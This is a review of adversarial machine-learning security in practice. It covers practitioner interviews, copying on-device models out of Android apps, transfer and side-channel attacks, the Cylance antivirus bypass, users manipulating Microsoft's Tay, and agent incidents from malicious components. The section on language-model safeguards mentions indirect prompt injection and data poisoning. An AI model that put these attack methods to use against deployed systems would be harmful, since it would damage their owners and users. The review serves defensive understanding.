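Thirteen participants mentioned a defence. All thirteen named ordinary security, such as passwords or encryption, and eight also mentioned a measure that makes the model itself harder to attack. Participants often used these measures without intending them as defences. Three had people in the loop for reasons unrelated to security, while two others knew that this hinders attackers. Of three participants who used interpretable models, only one did so as a defence. Two retrained their models just to improve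 them, and two more saw retraining as protection.

An accidental defence is easy to lose. A company that replaces its human reviewers with software to save money may remove its only protection against evasion, and nobody will object on security grounds because nobody knew the reviewers provided it.

Bieringer and colleagues use a generous definition of a defence, counting anything that makes an attacker's work harder, so a practice they count may protect less than it seems to. One participant's team collected the inputs on which its model was uncertain and used them to train the next version. That would catch a clumsy attacker, but a skilled one looks for an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence, which the team would never collect. If outsiders supply the inputs and nobody checks the labels, the routine could even let an attacker poison the training data. The researchers did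 not assess whether the nine participants who believed in their defences were right.

Some of this confidence faded once attacks on models came up. Five of the 15 didn't mention them until the interviewers asked, and three of those five were among the six who felt insecure about the subject when it was discussed. Those three, at least, don't seem to have stayed silent because they had considered the danger and dismissed it.

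### Little reason to learn

Mink and colleagues studied the organisations people work in as well as their beliefs. They recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, paid $89 for a 90-minute interview and did not mention security in the advertisement. Their sample is therefore probably less tilted towards enthusiasts than those of the earlier surveys, though it is young (average age 27). Nearly half of the 21 participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had any defence against it. The researchers wanted to identify barriers, not measure how common each one is, so they give few exact counts and mostly write "several".

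One barrier is that practitioners are rarely required to learn about these attacks. The field produces more than anyone can read, and participants mostly learned what their projects, employers or degrees required. Only one, who worked in defence intelligence, could recall an assigned task that involved attacks on models. Company training covered passwords and phishing. Some participants had taken more specialised security courses because clients or regulators expected them to, but those courses did not cover attacks on models either.

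Three participants had come across the subject during a master's degree. Two took courses that consisted largely of reading research papers, and the third remembered two or three lectures on data privacy. All three could name at least one threat to a real system, but none could describe a concrete defence.

Others had learned about the attacks by chance, from podcasts, blogs or social media, which tended to focus on them and leave out the defences. Those who wanted to learn more had to read research papers, which several found hard to understand or apply at work. Colleagues rarely helped, because only the participant in defence intelligence had any who specialised in the subject. One engineer's company held lunchtime talks to introduce staff to ideas from other teams, but the engineer said none had dealt with security.

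This lack of demand tends to sustain itself. Clients and managers set a project's requirements, and participants thought it unlikely that either knew or cared about attacks on models. Teams then learn what the requirements call for. Even in defence, one participant's team had to raise the subject with the companies that supplied its data, whose staff would reply that they had once read a paper about it.

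Some participants also saw security as someone else's profession. One engineer considered security and computer science "completely separate fields". Several others wanted to learn more as soon as the interviewers explained the danger, so their earlier lack of interest had much to do with not having been told about it.

### Tests that miss attacks

Only one of the 21 participants had tested a model's resistance to attack before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks. Nearly all measured accuracy or something similar, but on ordinary examples, which reveal little about evasion.

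One data scientist told colleagues to give the model any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke it. This is the right attitude and may well expose crude weaknesses. But people who test by hand tend to try negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences, and are unlikely to find the small change that an attacker would compute.

Monitoring had similar gaps. One engineer's team compared its current data with the previous month's, which might reveal a large poisoning attack but probably not evasion. If a model handles 100,000 inputs a month and an attacker alters 20 of them, the error rate rises by at most 0.02 percentage points. Another participant's team waited for its client to report errors. This works for honest mistakes, but a borrower who has tricked a lending model into approving his application will not report it.

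So a team can be under attack for months and see nothing unusual. It may then conclude, like the developer whose users uploaded images, that nobody is interested in attacking it. The team then sees no need for monitoring, and is unlikely to discover its mistake without it.

### Unclear ownership and competing goals

A team that finds a weakness still needs somebody to fix it. When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for the security of models, different participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff and the owner of the company. One data scientist said, "There's no person as such, responsible for the security". Only one participant knew of a dedicated team. A few took some responsibility without being asked, such as a software engineer who had removed private information from a data set because it seemed right. Several others did only what their role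 or the company's rules required.

Dividing the work among teams makes this worse, because an attack can start in one team's area and take effect in another's. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants false records while data engineers are collecting data, data scientists train a model on those records, and the damage appears only after deployment. The backdoor can get through even if each team does its own job properly. In the interviews, data scientists often did not know how their data had been gathered or checked, and a data engineer knew little about the models that colleagues would build with the data. One data scientist's team simply took the client's data and trained on it. The manager in banking had never worked on a project with the security team.

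Research on attacks usually examines a single model, but the start-up participants described whole workflows, which in six of the 15 interviews contained several models or several separate pipelines. An engineer who reads a paper about evasion must first work out which of the company's models it applies to and who controls that model's inputs. Thinking about the whole system at once can also make it hard to know where to start defending it. When asked to describe a specific threat, one participant in cybersecurity replied that threats were everywhere, both inside and outside the company.

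Defences also compete with other goals. An engineer with 14 years of experience told Mink and colleagues that project schedules were so short that nobody had the time or energy to develop defences. The participant in defence intelligence thought a company would need three or four very expensive specialists, costing millions of dollars a year in total.

Some defences also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. An analyst who worked on financial predictions said that the bank would not accept this because it didn't want to lose money, and that the security staff would have to adapt. There is a financial case for the bank's position. Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions a year and a defence lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. The 1,000 extra mistakes, at €200 each, would cost €200,000 a year. If a successful attack would cost €2 million, the defence pays for itself only if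 it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than ten percentage points. A bank that neither tests its models for weaknesses nor monitors them for attacks can hardly estimate that chance, so it will usually choose to avoid the certain cost.

Many participants would have liked protection that came with the tools they already used. They said they would look for a Python package or a function in their cloud service. Several free toolkits existed, but none of the 21 participants knew of one. (In the Microsoft study, some organisations went further and assumed that popular libraries and cloud services were already hardened against attack.)

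### Safeguards for language models

More recent interviews suggest that knowing about a safeguard is often not enough. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 staff of security operations centres at 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. All of them had used language models.

Participants did not use much of what they recommended. Almost all the interviews mentioned retrieval-augmented generation as a safeguard, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question, but only one participant reported using it. Participants also recommended fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one's own data, but none had done it. Almost all agreed that running models on the organisation's own computers would prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services at work.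 This last gap may be smaller than it looks, because some centres used more than one kind of hosting and could have kept their sensitive data off the public cloud.

Human review was the exception. Participants said that checking the model's output was standard practice, although a few admitted that they did not always do it.

Most of these safeguards are meant to make a model more reliable. Retrieval and fine-tuning are supposed to stop it from inventing facts or giving answers too general to be useful, and neither is primarily a defence against attackers. Retrieval can even help attackers by exposing the model to indirect prompt injection. The study therefore can't show how many centres were defended against attacks, but it does show that people can know about a safeguard, favour it and still not have it. Participants said they lacked the data, resources or expertise for fine-tuning. Many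 also felt pressure from competitors to adopt language models quickly, whether or not the safeguards were ready.

These participants were well aware of attacks. The researchers had deliberately left attack techniques off the list of risks they presented, but many participants brought up prompt injection and data poisoning themselves. One analyst warned that no reliable defence against prompt injection existed yet. The contrast with the start-up interviews is probably due to the participants' profession at least as much as to the passage of time.

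The idea of an attacker as an intruder still had some influence. A security engineer rated the risk of attack as high for language models that the public can use and lower for private ones, which fewer people can type into. But another participant's centre had built an application to analyse more than 300 emails that had slipped past its spam filter. Some of the text such an application reads will come from attackers, even if the application is private.

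Responsibility was also unclear. One head of security asked whether the analyst, the manager, the head of security or the supplier would be blamed if a language model made a mistake. Another company had rules, but its head of security reported that employees forwarded data to their private email accounts so that they could enter it into ChatGPT.

### Ignorance and priorities

Of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed, 20 had no defence. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning. If that means ten people, then the 20 without a defence were split about evenly between those who had heard of it and those who had not. The survey by Boenisch and colleagues points to a similar split. If 55% of respondents recognised a given attack and 15% had a protection against it, then 85% had no protection, including about 45% who did not recognise the attack and 40% who did.

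Telling everyone about the attacks would probably close less than half the gap. On the same figures, 15 of every 55 people who recognised an attack had a protection, or 27%. If everyone else learned to recognise the attack and then behaved the same way, the share with a protection would rise from 15% to 27%, leaving nearly three quarters without one. The actual rise would probably be smaller, since some of the people who already knew about an attack will have learned about it because their work gave them a reason to defend against it. In the interviews by Mink and colleagues, only about one in eleven of those who knew of the subject had a defence.

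The rest of the shortfall may reflect a lack of knowledge as well as priorities. Many people who had heard of the attacks misunderstood them, and the three who had studied them at university could not describe a defence. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to find practitioners who understand the attacks well, could defend against them and choose not to. Neither interview study includes such a group. The participant in defence intelligence had expert colleagues and also saw attacks constantly, so it's impossible to tell whether the knowledge or the pressure mattered more.

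The two causes also overlap, because one person's ignorance can look like a matter of priorities to another. If a client has never heard of poisoning, the contract won't cover it. The manager then allots no time to it, and the engineer, who may know what poisoning is, reports that the project has other priorities.

Simple unawareness of the attacks probably accounts for well under half of the missing defences. Among practitioners who have heard of them, a lack of time, of client demand and of anyone responsible for defence seems to be at least as much of an obstacle as gaps in their knowledge, though this rests on a few dozen interviews. Some teams that rank the danger low may be right, but most of those interviewed had never tested a model against an attack, so they had little basis for the ranking.

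## Machine learning inside phones, sensors and other devices

A model has much less protection from attack inside a phone, camera or sensor that a company has sold than on the company's own server. On the server, the model file stays in the data centre, and the company can limit how many queries an account sends and replace the model overnight. This gives some protection even if nobody at the company has heard of adversarial machine learning.

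Companies still have good reasons to run models on devices. An on-device model works without a network connection, responds quickly, keeps the user's data on the device and saves the cost of a server.

### What the attacker gains

Anyone who buys a device with a machine learning model on it also gets the model. The buyer can copy the model file or, if the file is hard to read, open the case and measure the hardware while the model runs. The buyer can also try as many inputs as they like. Many unusual queries to an online service might show up in its logs, but nobody else sees the inputs tried on a device that is offline. If the manufacturer discovers a weakness, the fix only helps devices that receive updates.

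Devices also differ greatly in memory. A modern phone has gigabytes and can run much the same security software as a laptop. A microcontroller, the single-chip computer inside a fitness band or a factory sensor, often has a few hundred kilobytes. Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TinyML Security*, a survey of attacks on machine learning in microcontrollers, point out that such a device can also be harder to query than an online service. The service accepts whatever file a customer sends, but the device takes its input from a sensor, so an attacker has to stage something in front of the sensor or tap the wiring behind it. Once he has copied the model, he can query it on his own computer instead.

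### Copying models out of phone apps

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, tested how hard it is to copy models from apps. They downloaded 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores. Their software unpacked each app, searched it for the names of machine-learning libraries and looked for files that were probably models. It found on-device models in 1,468 apps, about 3%.

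To tell whether a model was encrypted, the software measured the file's entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i. A byte can have 256 values. In an encrypted file they all occur about equally often, which brings H close to its maximum of 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and Sun and colleagues set the threshold for encryption at 7.99.

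By this test, 602 of the apps (41%) did not protect their models, so anyone could copy them by downloading and unpacking the app. Some encrypted files probably fell just below the test's threshold, because it was the average score of a sample of encrypted files. The test also wrongly passed some apps. When the researchers looked closely at 23 Google Play apps that had passed as encrypted, two did not use encryption and one did not use machine learning.

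Sun and colleagues took the 41% of apps with unprotected models as a sign that many developers don't know about model stealing. They may be right, but a developer who ships a free public model has no secret to protect. Encryption also often depends on the supplier, so a developer can ship an encrypted model without having heard of model stealing. More than 79% of apps built with software from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face recognition, had protected models, compared with around 20% of apps built with Google's free TensorFlow software.

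The vendors' replies are better evidence about awareness, but there are only five. Sun and colleagues had contacted 12 major vendors whose models they had obtained. One of the five had not known that its models could leak, and another had not known what harm a leak could do. Two knew of the problem but had no practical way to protect their models. The fifth had encrypted its models and began discussing internally how to improve the encryption.

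Encryption protects a model less well on a phone than on a server, because the phone must decrypt the model before running it and the attacker controls the phone. Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phones, watched them with a widely used analysis tool and, in most cases, copied the model from memory just before the app freed that memory. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package again, but the phone had removed both layers of encryption by the time it used the models.

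The researchers tried this on 82 of the 866 apps with encrypted models. They could get the machine-learning feature to run in only 29, often because an app required a local phone number or bank account, and they recovered models from 18 of those 29 (62%). Because many apps share models, they estimate that the same method would expose 347 apps, or 40% of those with encryption. They didn't attack all 347, and they had deliberately picked widely shared models, so a random selection of 82 apps would probably have affected fewer. (The paper prints 66% and 43% for these two shares, but its own counts give 62% and 40%.)

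Later studies found much the same weakness. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of attacks and defences, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted about 16,500 models. Copying from the app package worked for 49% of all models and 34% of distinct ones. In another study from the same year, an automated tool reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 leading apps (83%). These rates measure different things and don't form a trend. The larger study also found that more advanced techniques, such as extraction from memory, frequently failed on real apps, so the 62% may overstate attackers' success.

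### The cost per target

If studying one copy of a model costs C and the same model runs on N devices, the cost per target is C/N.

Sun and colleagues budgeted two hours for each of 82 apps, or 164 hours in total. That is about nine hours for each of the 18 successes, not counting the time they spent writing their tools. One of the recovered models, a face detector, was in 77 apps, so nine hours of work comes to seven minutes per app. Several of the apps had at least 10 million downloads. If an hour of the attacker's time is worth €100, the nine hours cost €900, or less than a hundredth of a cent per download.

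This leaves out the cost of carrying out the attack on each target. If that cost is d, the full cost per target is

C/N + d

The cost of attacking each target, d, hardly matters to a thief who only wants the model, because one copy is enough. For someone who wants to fool the face check in a loan app, d includes the cost of getting each victim's identity details. For someone who wants to mislead factory sensors, it includes the cost of getting into each factory. If studying the model costs €20,000 (C), there are 100,000 targets (N) and d is €500, studying the model adds only 20 cents to the cost of each attack, but attacking every factory would still cost about €50 million. Scale helps attackers most when they can reach many devices cheaply.

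The manufacturer's costs rise with N. A 50-cent security chip in each of a million devices costs €500,000.

### From one model to another

An attacker who can't copy the target's file can still prepare a transfer attack on a substitute. The linear classifier from the first section shows why an imperfect substitute can be good enough. It has 1,000 inputs, each weight has size 0.1, and the score is -0.6. The attacker can change each input by e = 0.01 but has to take the directions from the substitute's weights. Where the two models' weights have the same sign, his change raises the target's score. Where the signs differ, it lowers the score. If the signs agree for a share a of the inputs, the score rises by

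e × (2a − 1) × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If all the signs agree, the rise is 1.0, as before. If 90% agree, it is 0.8, which still flips the answer. If 70% agree, it is only 0.4, but the attacker can double e to compensate. If only half agree, as would happen with guessing, the attack has no effect.

The same formula explains why moving a model to a small device offers little protection. To save memory, developers usually store its weights at lower precision. Rounding can turn a tiny weight into zero, but it normally doesn't change a weight's sign, so *a* stays close to 1.

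Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues at AIShield, a Bosch unit that works on AI security, tested this in practice in *Enhancing TinyML Security* (2024). On a powerful computer, they trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise three hand gestures, and used the fast gradient sign method to generate adversarial examples. They then converted the networks and ran them on two cheap boards, a Raspberry Pi computer with a gigabyte of memory and an ESP32 microcontroller with 520 kilobytes.

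| | Raspberry Pi, digits | ESP32, gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 99.3% | 92.4% |
| Misclassified at attack strength 0.1 | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| Highest misclassification rate | 67.9% (strength 0.31) | 95.8% (strength 0.9) |
| Accuracy of a copy trained on the model's answers | 90% | 69.2% |

The highest rates were the same on the boards as on the computer. This is to be expected if each board ran a converted version of the network the researchers had attacked, as seems to have been the case. The experiment therefore shows that an attack carries over from one machine to another, but it doesn't show that an attack carries over between separately trained models. Shah and colleagues trained copies by querying the originals, but they don't report whether examples prepared on the copies fooled the originals.

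Shah and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but if the pixels run from 0 to 1, an attack strength of 0.31 is 79 of the 255 brightness steps, which anyone would notice. The gesture test was probably small. Six of the nine percentages reported for it are multiples of 1/118 after rounding, which would fit a test on 118 recordings. The researchers altered stored data rather than anything in front of a sensor, and they tested no defences.

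Other results on compressed models are mixed. Huckelberry and colleagues cite one study in which models with heavily rounded weights were about as easy to fool as the originals, and another in which compressed networks withstood at least 98% of the adversarial examples given to the full-precision versions. Perhaps the examples in the second study barely crossed the boundary between two answers, so a little rounding made them fail.

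Studies of real apps, summarised by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, provide better evidence that attacks transfer between different models. In one study, researchers recorded an app's inputs and outputs, trained a substitute model on them and attacked the app with examples prepared on the substitute. This worked 67% of the time on average across ten apps. Another group took advantage of developers' habit of building on public models. They identified the public model an app was built from, used it to help prepare their examples and reported success rates above 70% on real Android apps.

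A full copy of a model is still far more useful to an attacker than a substitute. Developers usually convert a model into a compact form that can make predictions but can't compute the gradients that the strongest attacks need. Butt, Qayyum and colleagues (2022), in *Towards secure private and trustworthy human-centric embedded machine learning*, note that earlier researchers mostly treated such models as black boxes because they seemed too hard to convert back. Butt and colleagues extracted the weights of one model by hand, rebuilt it in an ordinary format and attacked it with full knowledge of its internals. In a later study described by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, researchers similarly converted 93% of 244 models from real apps. Attacks then succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks without access to the model's internals.

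### Measuring and reprogramming small chips

On a microcontroller, the attacker may not need to read the model file. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with its calculations, a leak that security researchers call a side channel. To find a weight, the attacker feeds in many known inputs and records the signal. He then predicts how the signal should vary across those inputs for each possible value of the weight, and keeps the value whose prediction best matches the recording. Huckelberry and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batina and others used electromagnetic measurements on two common microcontrollers to recover a network's layers, neurons and weights.

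Engineers can hide these signals by mixing random numbers into the calculations, but in the worst case this takes more than seven times the processing and eleven times the memory. Few small devices have that much to spare. In one example from the survey, a model that detects spoken keywords left a chip with about 100 of its 320 kilobytes of working memory free, along with 312 kilobytes of storage. The library that would protect the device's internet traffic needs between 45 and 300 kilobytes, plus about 40 for the network code, so only a basic version would fit.

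Other defences use very little of the device's resources. Simple encryption takes about a kilobyte. Adversarial training takes place before the device ships and adds nothing to the finished model. Huckelberry and colleagues summarise a study by Costa and Pinto in which defences of this kind worked on models shrunk for microcontrollers as well as on full-size ones. Defences that clean up each input on the device were often too demanding. A shortage of memory is therefore a better explanation for a missing side-channel defence than for a model not trained to resist evasion.

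Many boards have a connection that engineers use to find faults during development. If the manufacturer forgets to close it, an attacker can read the chip's memory through it. Researchers have done this with three Amazon products and with devices from Google, LG, Samsung and Asus. Many chips have a setting that blocks this access, although some of the smallest can protect only part of their memory.

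Updates can fix a vulnerable device, but attackers can also exploit the update process. A microcontroller often stores its system software, application and model as a single block, so changing the model means rewriting all three, usually over a wireless link. Huckelberry and colleagues describe one update system that checks whether the data arrived undamaged but not who sent it. An attacker who understood that system could install their own model. Some update software does verify the sender, and it takes up about 55 kilobytes, including the network code.

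Huckelberry and colleagues rated each attack on a standard ten-point severity scale. Malicious updates and message tampering each scored 7.5, while adversarial examples and model stealing each scored 4.2. Ordinary security measures can address the two highest-scoring problems. The low score for model stealing partly reflects the assumption that the attacker needs physical access to the device. An attacker does need one device to copy the model, but can then use the copy to prepare attacks on devices they have never handled.

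### Altered road signs

An attacker can also change what a device's sensor captures without tampering with the device itself. Huckelberry and colleagues cite an experiment in which Eykholt and others altered physical road signs so that an image classifier misclassified them, in some cases with 100% confidence.

A sticker covers only a small part of the picture, but it can change that part a lot. If it covers 50 of the linear classifier's 1,000 inputs, and the weights on those inputs add up to 5, changing each input by 0.01 would raise the score by only 0.05. A change of 0.2, which is easy with black and white tape, would raise it by 1.0 and flip the answer. An attacker who works with physical objects therefore has little reason to spread faint noise over the whole image.

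The sticker also has to work from different distances and angles, against different backgrounds and through an imperfect camera. Huckelberry and colleagues consider such attacks very difficult in practice for these reasons. The result they cite shows a classifier giving a wrong label, not a car failing to stop. If a car classifies the same sign 20 times as it approaches and uses the majority result, a sticker that works only at ten metres won't change that result.

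### What device developers say

In spring 2021, Gopalakrishna, Anandayuvaraj and colleagues surveyed people who build devices with machine learning (*If security is required*). They received 25 responses, 14 of them complete, and interviewed four of the respondents. About 41% of those surveyed described themselves as students, so the results are limited evidence about industry.

The developers' main concern about security was its cost. One senior developer said, "First of all you must decide if security is required", and doubted that the market would accept protection that noticeably raised the price of the parts. Gopalakrishna and colleagues conclude that engineers put less into security when nobody explicitly requires it, which agrees with what Mink and colleagues heard from practitioners in general. This suggests that a client's contract or a product-security law may affect a device's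 security more than its engineers' knowledge does.

The interviewees worried most about theft of the model through reverse engineering. This seems sensible, given how easily researchers have copied models from apps. But the interviewees described such theft as a loss of intellectual property, and a company that thinks of it only in this way may not protect a model that was cheap to build. For example, the model in a door lock might cost little to replace, but a burglar could use a stolen copy to work out how to get in.

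Gopalakrishna and colleagues report that the developers knew about data poisoning, and one interviewee insisted that training data must come from a trusted source. The study doesn't report how well they understood evasion. One engineer recalled that slight distortions in clients' test data had made a model much less accurate, and recommended adding distorted data to the training set. This is close to adversarial training, although the distortions in the clients' data were accidental rather than computed by an attacker.

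Two of the developers' habits affect how exposed their systems are. Many respondents said they sent out updates to improve their models after release, so device makers don't always leave old models in place. Respondents also relied heavily on models from academic research, which they reused whole or adapted. An attacker can download the same models and prepare a transfer attack with them.

### Research on defences

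Researchers who work on defences for devices also concentrate on theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found 17 papers on attacks against on-device models and 44 on defences, published between 2019 and 2025. About half of the defences protect the model as intellectual property. About a third of the attack papers cover evasion, but none of the defence papers do.

Evasion on devices may still have defences that the review missed. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for papers that mention a phrase such as "on-device model" or "TinyML" in the title, abstract or keywords. This search would not have found a general paper on adversarial training, even if the method works on a phone. Costa and Pinto tested defences against evasion on microcontroller models, but the review does not seem to count their study.

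Defences against model theft also give some protection against evasion, because attackers may succeed far less often without the model's weights. In the study of converted models, their success rate fell from 89% to 10%. But attackers who trained substitute models for ten apps succeeded two times out of three without the weights.

Many proposed defences keep part of the model inside a secure area of the processor that other software can't read, which would make copying the model from memory much harder. However, in the study by Sun and colleagues, 54% of the apps with on-device models used the phone's graphics chip to speed up calculations, and software in the secure area can't easily use that chip. The smallest microcontrollers have no secure area.

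### Laboratory results and harm in the field

The evidence is strongest for model copying, because researchers took models from apps that millions of people had installed. Sun and colleagues found that 872 apps used a model to tell a live person from a photograph. They infer that a stolen model would help an attacker defeat such checks, which is plausible, but they did not test this by using a recovered model to get past a face check.

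Other results depend on steps an attacker would still have to complete. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study in which researchers inserted backdoors into the models of 54 of 116 apps. To harm anyone, an attacker would also have to get the altered app onto the victim's phone. The Bosch experiment and the side-channel measurements took place on the researchers' own boards.

The closest thing to actual misuse in these studies is the sharing of licences. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence for a commercial model, and 12 companies shared one of those licences. They think illegal use is likely but didn't confirm it, and some of the companies may have had an agreement. Cost is a clear motive, since one supplier charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline.

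None of these studies identifies a person or company harmed by an attack on an on-device model. They were not designed to look for victims, and the supplier and the app's developer might not notice a theft. With an offline licence, the supplier can't count the devices that run its model.

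## How attackers exploit systems whose owners do not expect them

An attacker often does not need a copy of the model. They can send inputs to a live service until one works, give bad examples to a model that learns from its users, tamper with a dataset or model that other teams download, or write text that a language model will process. In the documented cases, the owner usually knew about the kind of attack used or left no record of what they knew. The cases are therefore good evidence that systems are vulnerable but weak evidence that ignorance was the cause.

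### Trial and error against a live service

To attack by trial and error, a person has to be able to submit inputs and see the results, which any customer of an online lender can do. Suppose a fraudster sends invented loan applications, each with a chance p of approval. The chance that at least one of n applications succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, this comes to 63% after 100 applications and 95% after 300. The formula applies to a fraudster who learns nothing from earlier attempts. One who keeps the changes that seem to help will need fewer attempts, and he still doesn't have to know anything about machine learning.

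A start-up participant who worked in cybersecurity told Bieringer and colleagues about seeing "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI or the processes". The participant thought these people had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning, and had seen many deliberate circumventions but no sign of a systematic, scientific approach.

This is one person's account, with no company, method or sum of money named. The phrase "the AI or the processes" also leaves it unclear how often the criminals fooled a model. Some may instead have exploited a flaw in the surrounding procedure, such as a form that accepts the same identity twice. If they automated part of the work without understanding the model, they probably worked by trial and error, but this is an inference.

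The participant knew about the attacks, and their company had designed its own system with the standard ones in mind. The participant didn't believe in perfect security, so they relied on monitoring and vigilance, which they thought no company could fully automate. They didn't make clear whose systems the criminals had exploited. If the victims were clients, those clients' expectations are unknown.

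The obvious precaution is to limit attempts. If the lender in the example accepts five applications per identity, each identity gives the fraudster a 5% chance of success, and he needs 60 identities to make 300 attempts. The lender also has to look at applications together, because each may look normal by itself. A watchful lender would notice a run of nearly identical applications, each slightly different from the last one refused, that ends in an approval.

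### Malware disguised as a game

In a well-known 2019 attack on a commercial model, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney company Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance's antivirus software, PROTECT. The software used a neural network to sort program files into malicious and harmless ones, and they found that it would accept known malware if they added text strings from a certain video game to the end of the file. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), they bought a copy of the software and took it apart to see how it scored files, so the attack doesn't quite count as trial and error. They needed a copy of the model to find the weakness, but anyone who knew the strings could then exploit it without one.

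PROTECT gave each file a score from -1,000 (the most malicious) to 1,000 and wrote it in a log, which made the researchers' work easier. They also discovered that Cylance had given some families of legitimate programs special treatment to avoid false alarms. When they attached strings from a game to WannaCry, the ransomware that crippled hospitals in 2017, its score rose from -1,000 to 545. About 84% of several hundred malicious files got through. PROTECT also failed to stop altered malware when the researchers ran it on a protected virtual machine.

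Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's notice about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). CERT considered the attack easy at either rate. At 50%, an attacker with four different malicious programs would have a 94% chance of getting at least one past the detector, if the outcomes are independent.

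The attack worked because signs of harmlessness could outweigh any amount of evidence of malice. An attacker can't easily remove the malicious code, but he can add as much harmless material as he likes. Adding it would not fool a detector that counted only evidence of malice. Such a detector would probably raise more false alarms about games, though, and Ashkenazy thought the special treatment existed to prevent these. A second check that the model could not overrule would have been a less drastic precaution. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, said that PROTECT also used hand-written rules and signatures (strings typical of known malware), but that the AI took precedence over them.

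Cylance could have found the problem simply by adding text from permitted programs to known malware and checking whether the scores improved. Spammers had been getting past filters with well-chosen harmless words since at least 2004. Businesses that ran PROTECT had less chance of noticing, because to them a successful attack looked like a harmless file. CERT advised them to add another layer of detection, for example at the email server.

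Cylance knew about this kind of attack. Permeh told Vice that the company invested "a lot in adverse research" and accepted that its model might have overestimated how harmless some files were. It isn't known whether anyone there had tried adding strings to a file, or whether customers understood that someone could mislead the model.

The company learned of the bypass on 18 July 2019 and distributed a patch three days later. It then said it had fully fixed the flaw and, as SecurityWeek reported, played down its impact. CERT expected the patch to stop the strings Skylight had used and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by exploiting the features left in it. Neither CERT nor Vice reports that criminals used the bypass.

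### Tay and learning from users

If a system learns from its users, every user can contribute to its training data, and a coordinated group can contribute a large share. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and soon withdrew because of its racist and sexist posts. According to the usual account (e.g. Fortune, 2016), pranksters from message boards such as 4chan taught Tay to talk like this. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI, likewise treats the case as poisoned training data.

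In Microsoft's apology, Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack". PC World noted that he did not explain how the attack worked.

At least part of the attack on Tay relied on the command "repeat after me", which made Tay repeat the user's next words. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that reconstructed the events, reports that a user came across the command at about 16:50 and that somebody posted instructions on 4chan five minutes later.

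A chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without learning anything. If Microsoft's Tay only did this, its users were using a feature that Microsoft should have removed, and they didn't poison the system. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, makes a similar argument. According to the post, Tay used hand-written rules from an open-source chatbot library, and poor testing left the repeat rule in place. The blog Exploring Possibility Space argues instead that Tay used people's phrases as material for its later replies to others, which would count as poisoning. Both analyses come from outside Microsoft.

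Zeus News carried a report that Tay made offensive remarks about feminism and Caitlyn Jenner to people who had not dictated them, so simple repetition can't be the whole explanation. That doesn't prove that users had taught Tay those remarks. Microsoft had built the bot from public data, which it said it had cleaned and filtered, and some offensive material may have survived the filtering. However, MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) reports that Microsoft designed the system to incorporate text from its conversations, although the article objects to the word "learning" in connection with Tay.

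Users certainly manipulated Tay, probably in important part through the repeat command. The claim that they poisoned its training data is plausible but unproven. Tay made poisoning famous, and the Microsoft interviewers thought that organisations ranked poisoning as their top concern partly because they remembered the incident, even though it may have resulted largely from a leftover command.

The right precaution depends on which explanation is correct. Removing the command would have stopped the repetition. If Tay was also learning, Microsoft should have held new phrases for review before the bot could reuse them. A filter on Tay's posts would have helped in both cases. A watchful owner would have noticed many accounts starting their messages with the same three words within a short time. But an automatic limit would have been more useful than staff reading the logs, because only five minutes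 passed between the discovery of the command and the instructions on 4chan.

Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse and took responsibility for not foreseeing this one. The company thus expected hostile users. It isn't known whether Tay's designers had read any of the existing research on poisoning.

### Datasets, models and tools from outside

A team that downloads a dataset or a trained model relies on whoever prepared it and on everyone who could have altered it since. To exploit this, an attacker must publish a dataset or model that others will use, or alter one they already use. The usual result is a model with a backdoor, which the team's ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal.

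Many teams skip an easy check on whether a file has changed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. A team that records the hash when it approves a model can detect if somebody swaps the file later. The check doesn't help if the file was bad from the start. It also works poorly for a dataset made up of web addresses, because the pictures at those addresses can change while the list stays the same. The team needs hashes of the pictures themselves to detect those changes.

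The best recent figures on outside components cover tools and software packages. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected reports of incidents involving agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and takes actions such as running commands or sending email. Of the 199 incidents from 2025 and 2026 that met their criteria, 21 came from untrusted components, meaning tools or packages that were malicious from the start or that someone changed after the owner approved them.

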